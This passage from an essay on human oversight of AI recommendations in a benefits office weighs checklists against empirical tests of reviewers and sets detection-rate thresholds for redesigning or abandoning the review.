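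These replies make Green's demand for evidence more reasonable. If oversight works in some places and fails in others, an agency can't know whether its own oversight works until it checks.

Another objection is that testing is expensive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* compares checklists with empirical tests, and points out that tests need specialist skills and that their results may not carry over to another setting. It suggests starting with a checklist and adding tests if the results are unclear. That is sensible for a small firm that uses a tool to screen ten applicants a year, but much less convincing for an office that considers stopping 1,000 people's payments every month. Poland's job centres, for example, could have met a checklist requirement for a button that lets clerks refuse the result, but this would not have shown whether the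 clerks judged independently.

Green's standard could also protect a bad status quo, because caseworkers who decide without AI have seldom had to prove that they are accurate. If the benefits office used to wrongly stop 100 payments a month and would wrongly stop only 30 with the reviewed system, claimants would lose by waiting for perfect evidence. The office should therefore test the reviewed system against both the old way of working and the AI system alone. Public approval is easier to arrange for a public agency than for a bank or an employer, although banks and employers could publish their results.

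### When to redesign or abandon the review

The benefits office should decide what counts as failure before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever it finds. Gaube and colleagues list three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and "synergy", in which people and the system together do better than either alone. The office should aim for synergy, because review takes more than 500 hours of work a month and could still lead to worse decisions than the system would make alone.

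Whether a reviewer improves on the system depends on how the office weighs the two kinds of mistake. If a wrongful stop counts five points and a wrongly continued payment counts one, A's overrides are worth 5 × 42 − 18 = 192 points compared with accepting everything. C's are worth 113 and B's 73. If both mistakes count one point, A and C still improve on the system, but B does 39 points worse than the system alone.

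The office also needs a minimum detection rate, because a review can beat the system and still let too many people lose their rent money. Suppose it decides that reviewers must catch at least two thirds of wrong recommendations, and gives its four reviewers 80 different seeded cases over four months. Its rule might look like this:

| Seeded errors caught (of 80) | Detection rate, with 95% confidence interval | Response |
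|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30% (20% to 41%) | Pause the system and redesign the review |
| 52 | 65% (54% to 75%) | Keep testing, and start fixing the kinds of error that reviewers miss most |
| 64 | 80% (70% to 88%) | Continue, and test again after any major change to the system or the staff |

The office would also need a maximum false override rate, or reviewers could pass by overriding the system every time. Any redesign should address the problems found in the private tests, and the office should then test the redesign on new cases.

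If reviewers still fall below the minimum after a redesign, the office should abandon the review. It should do so at once if they can't tell wrong recommendations from correct ones even with the complete file, enough time and no recommendation on the screen, because more authority won't help them see the errors.

If the office abandons the review, it must not let the system stop payments by itself, because a system that is wrong about 60 people in every 1,000 isn't safe to use that way. The office should return to having caseworkers decide from the file, though it might still use the system to select which files they look at.

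The same arithmetic can favour automation when the system is much more accurate. If only one recommendation in 1,000 were wrong, a reviewer with A's rates would have a 70% chance of catching it but would also override about 19 correct ones. Where the law allows, people might then be better off with an automated decision and a quick appeal to someone who can change it.
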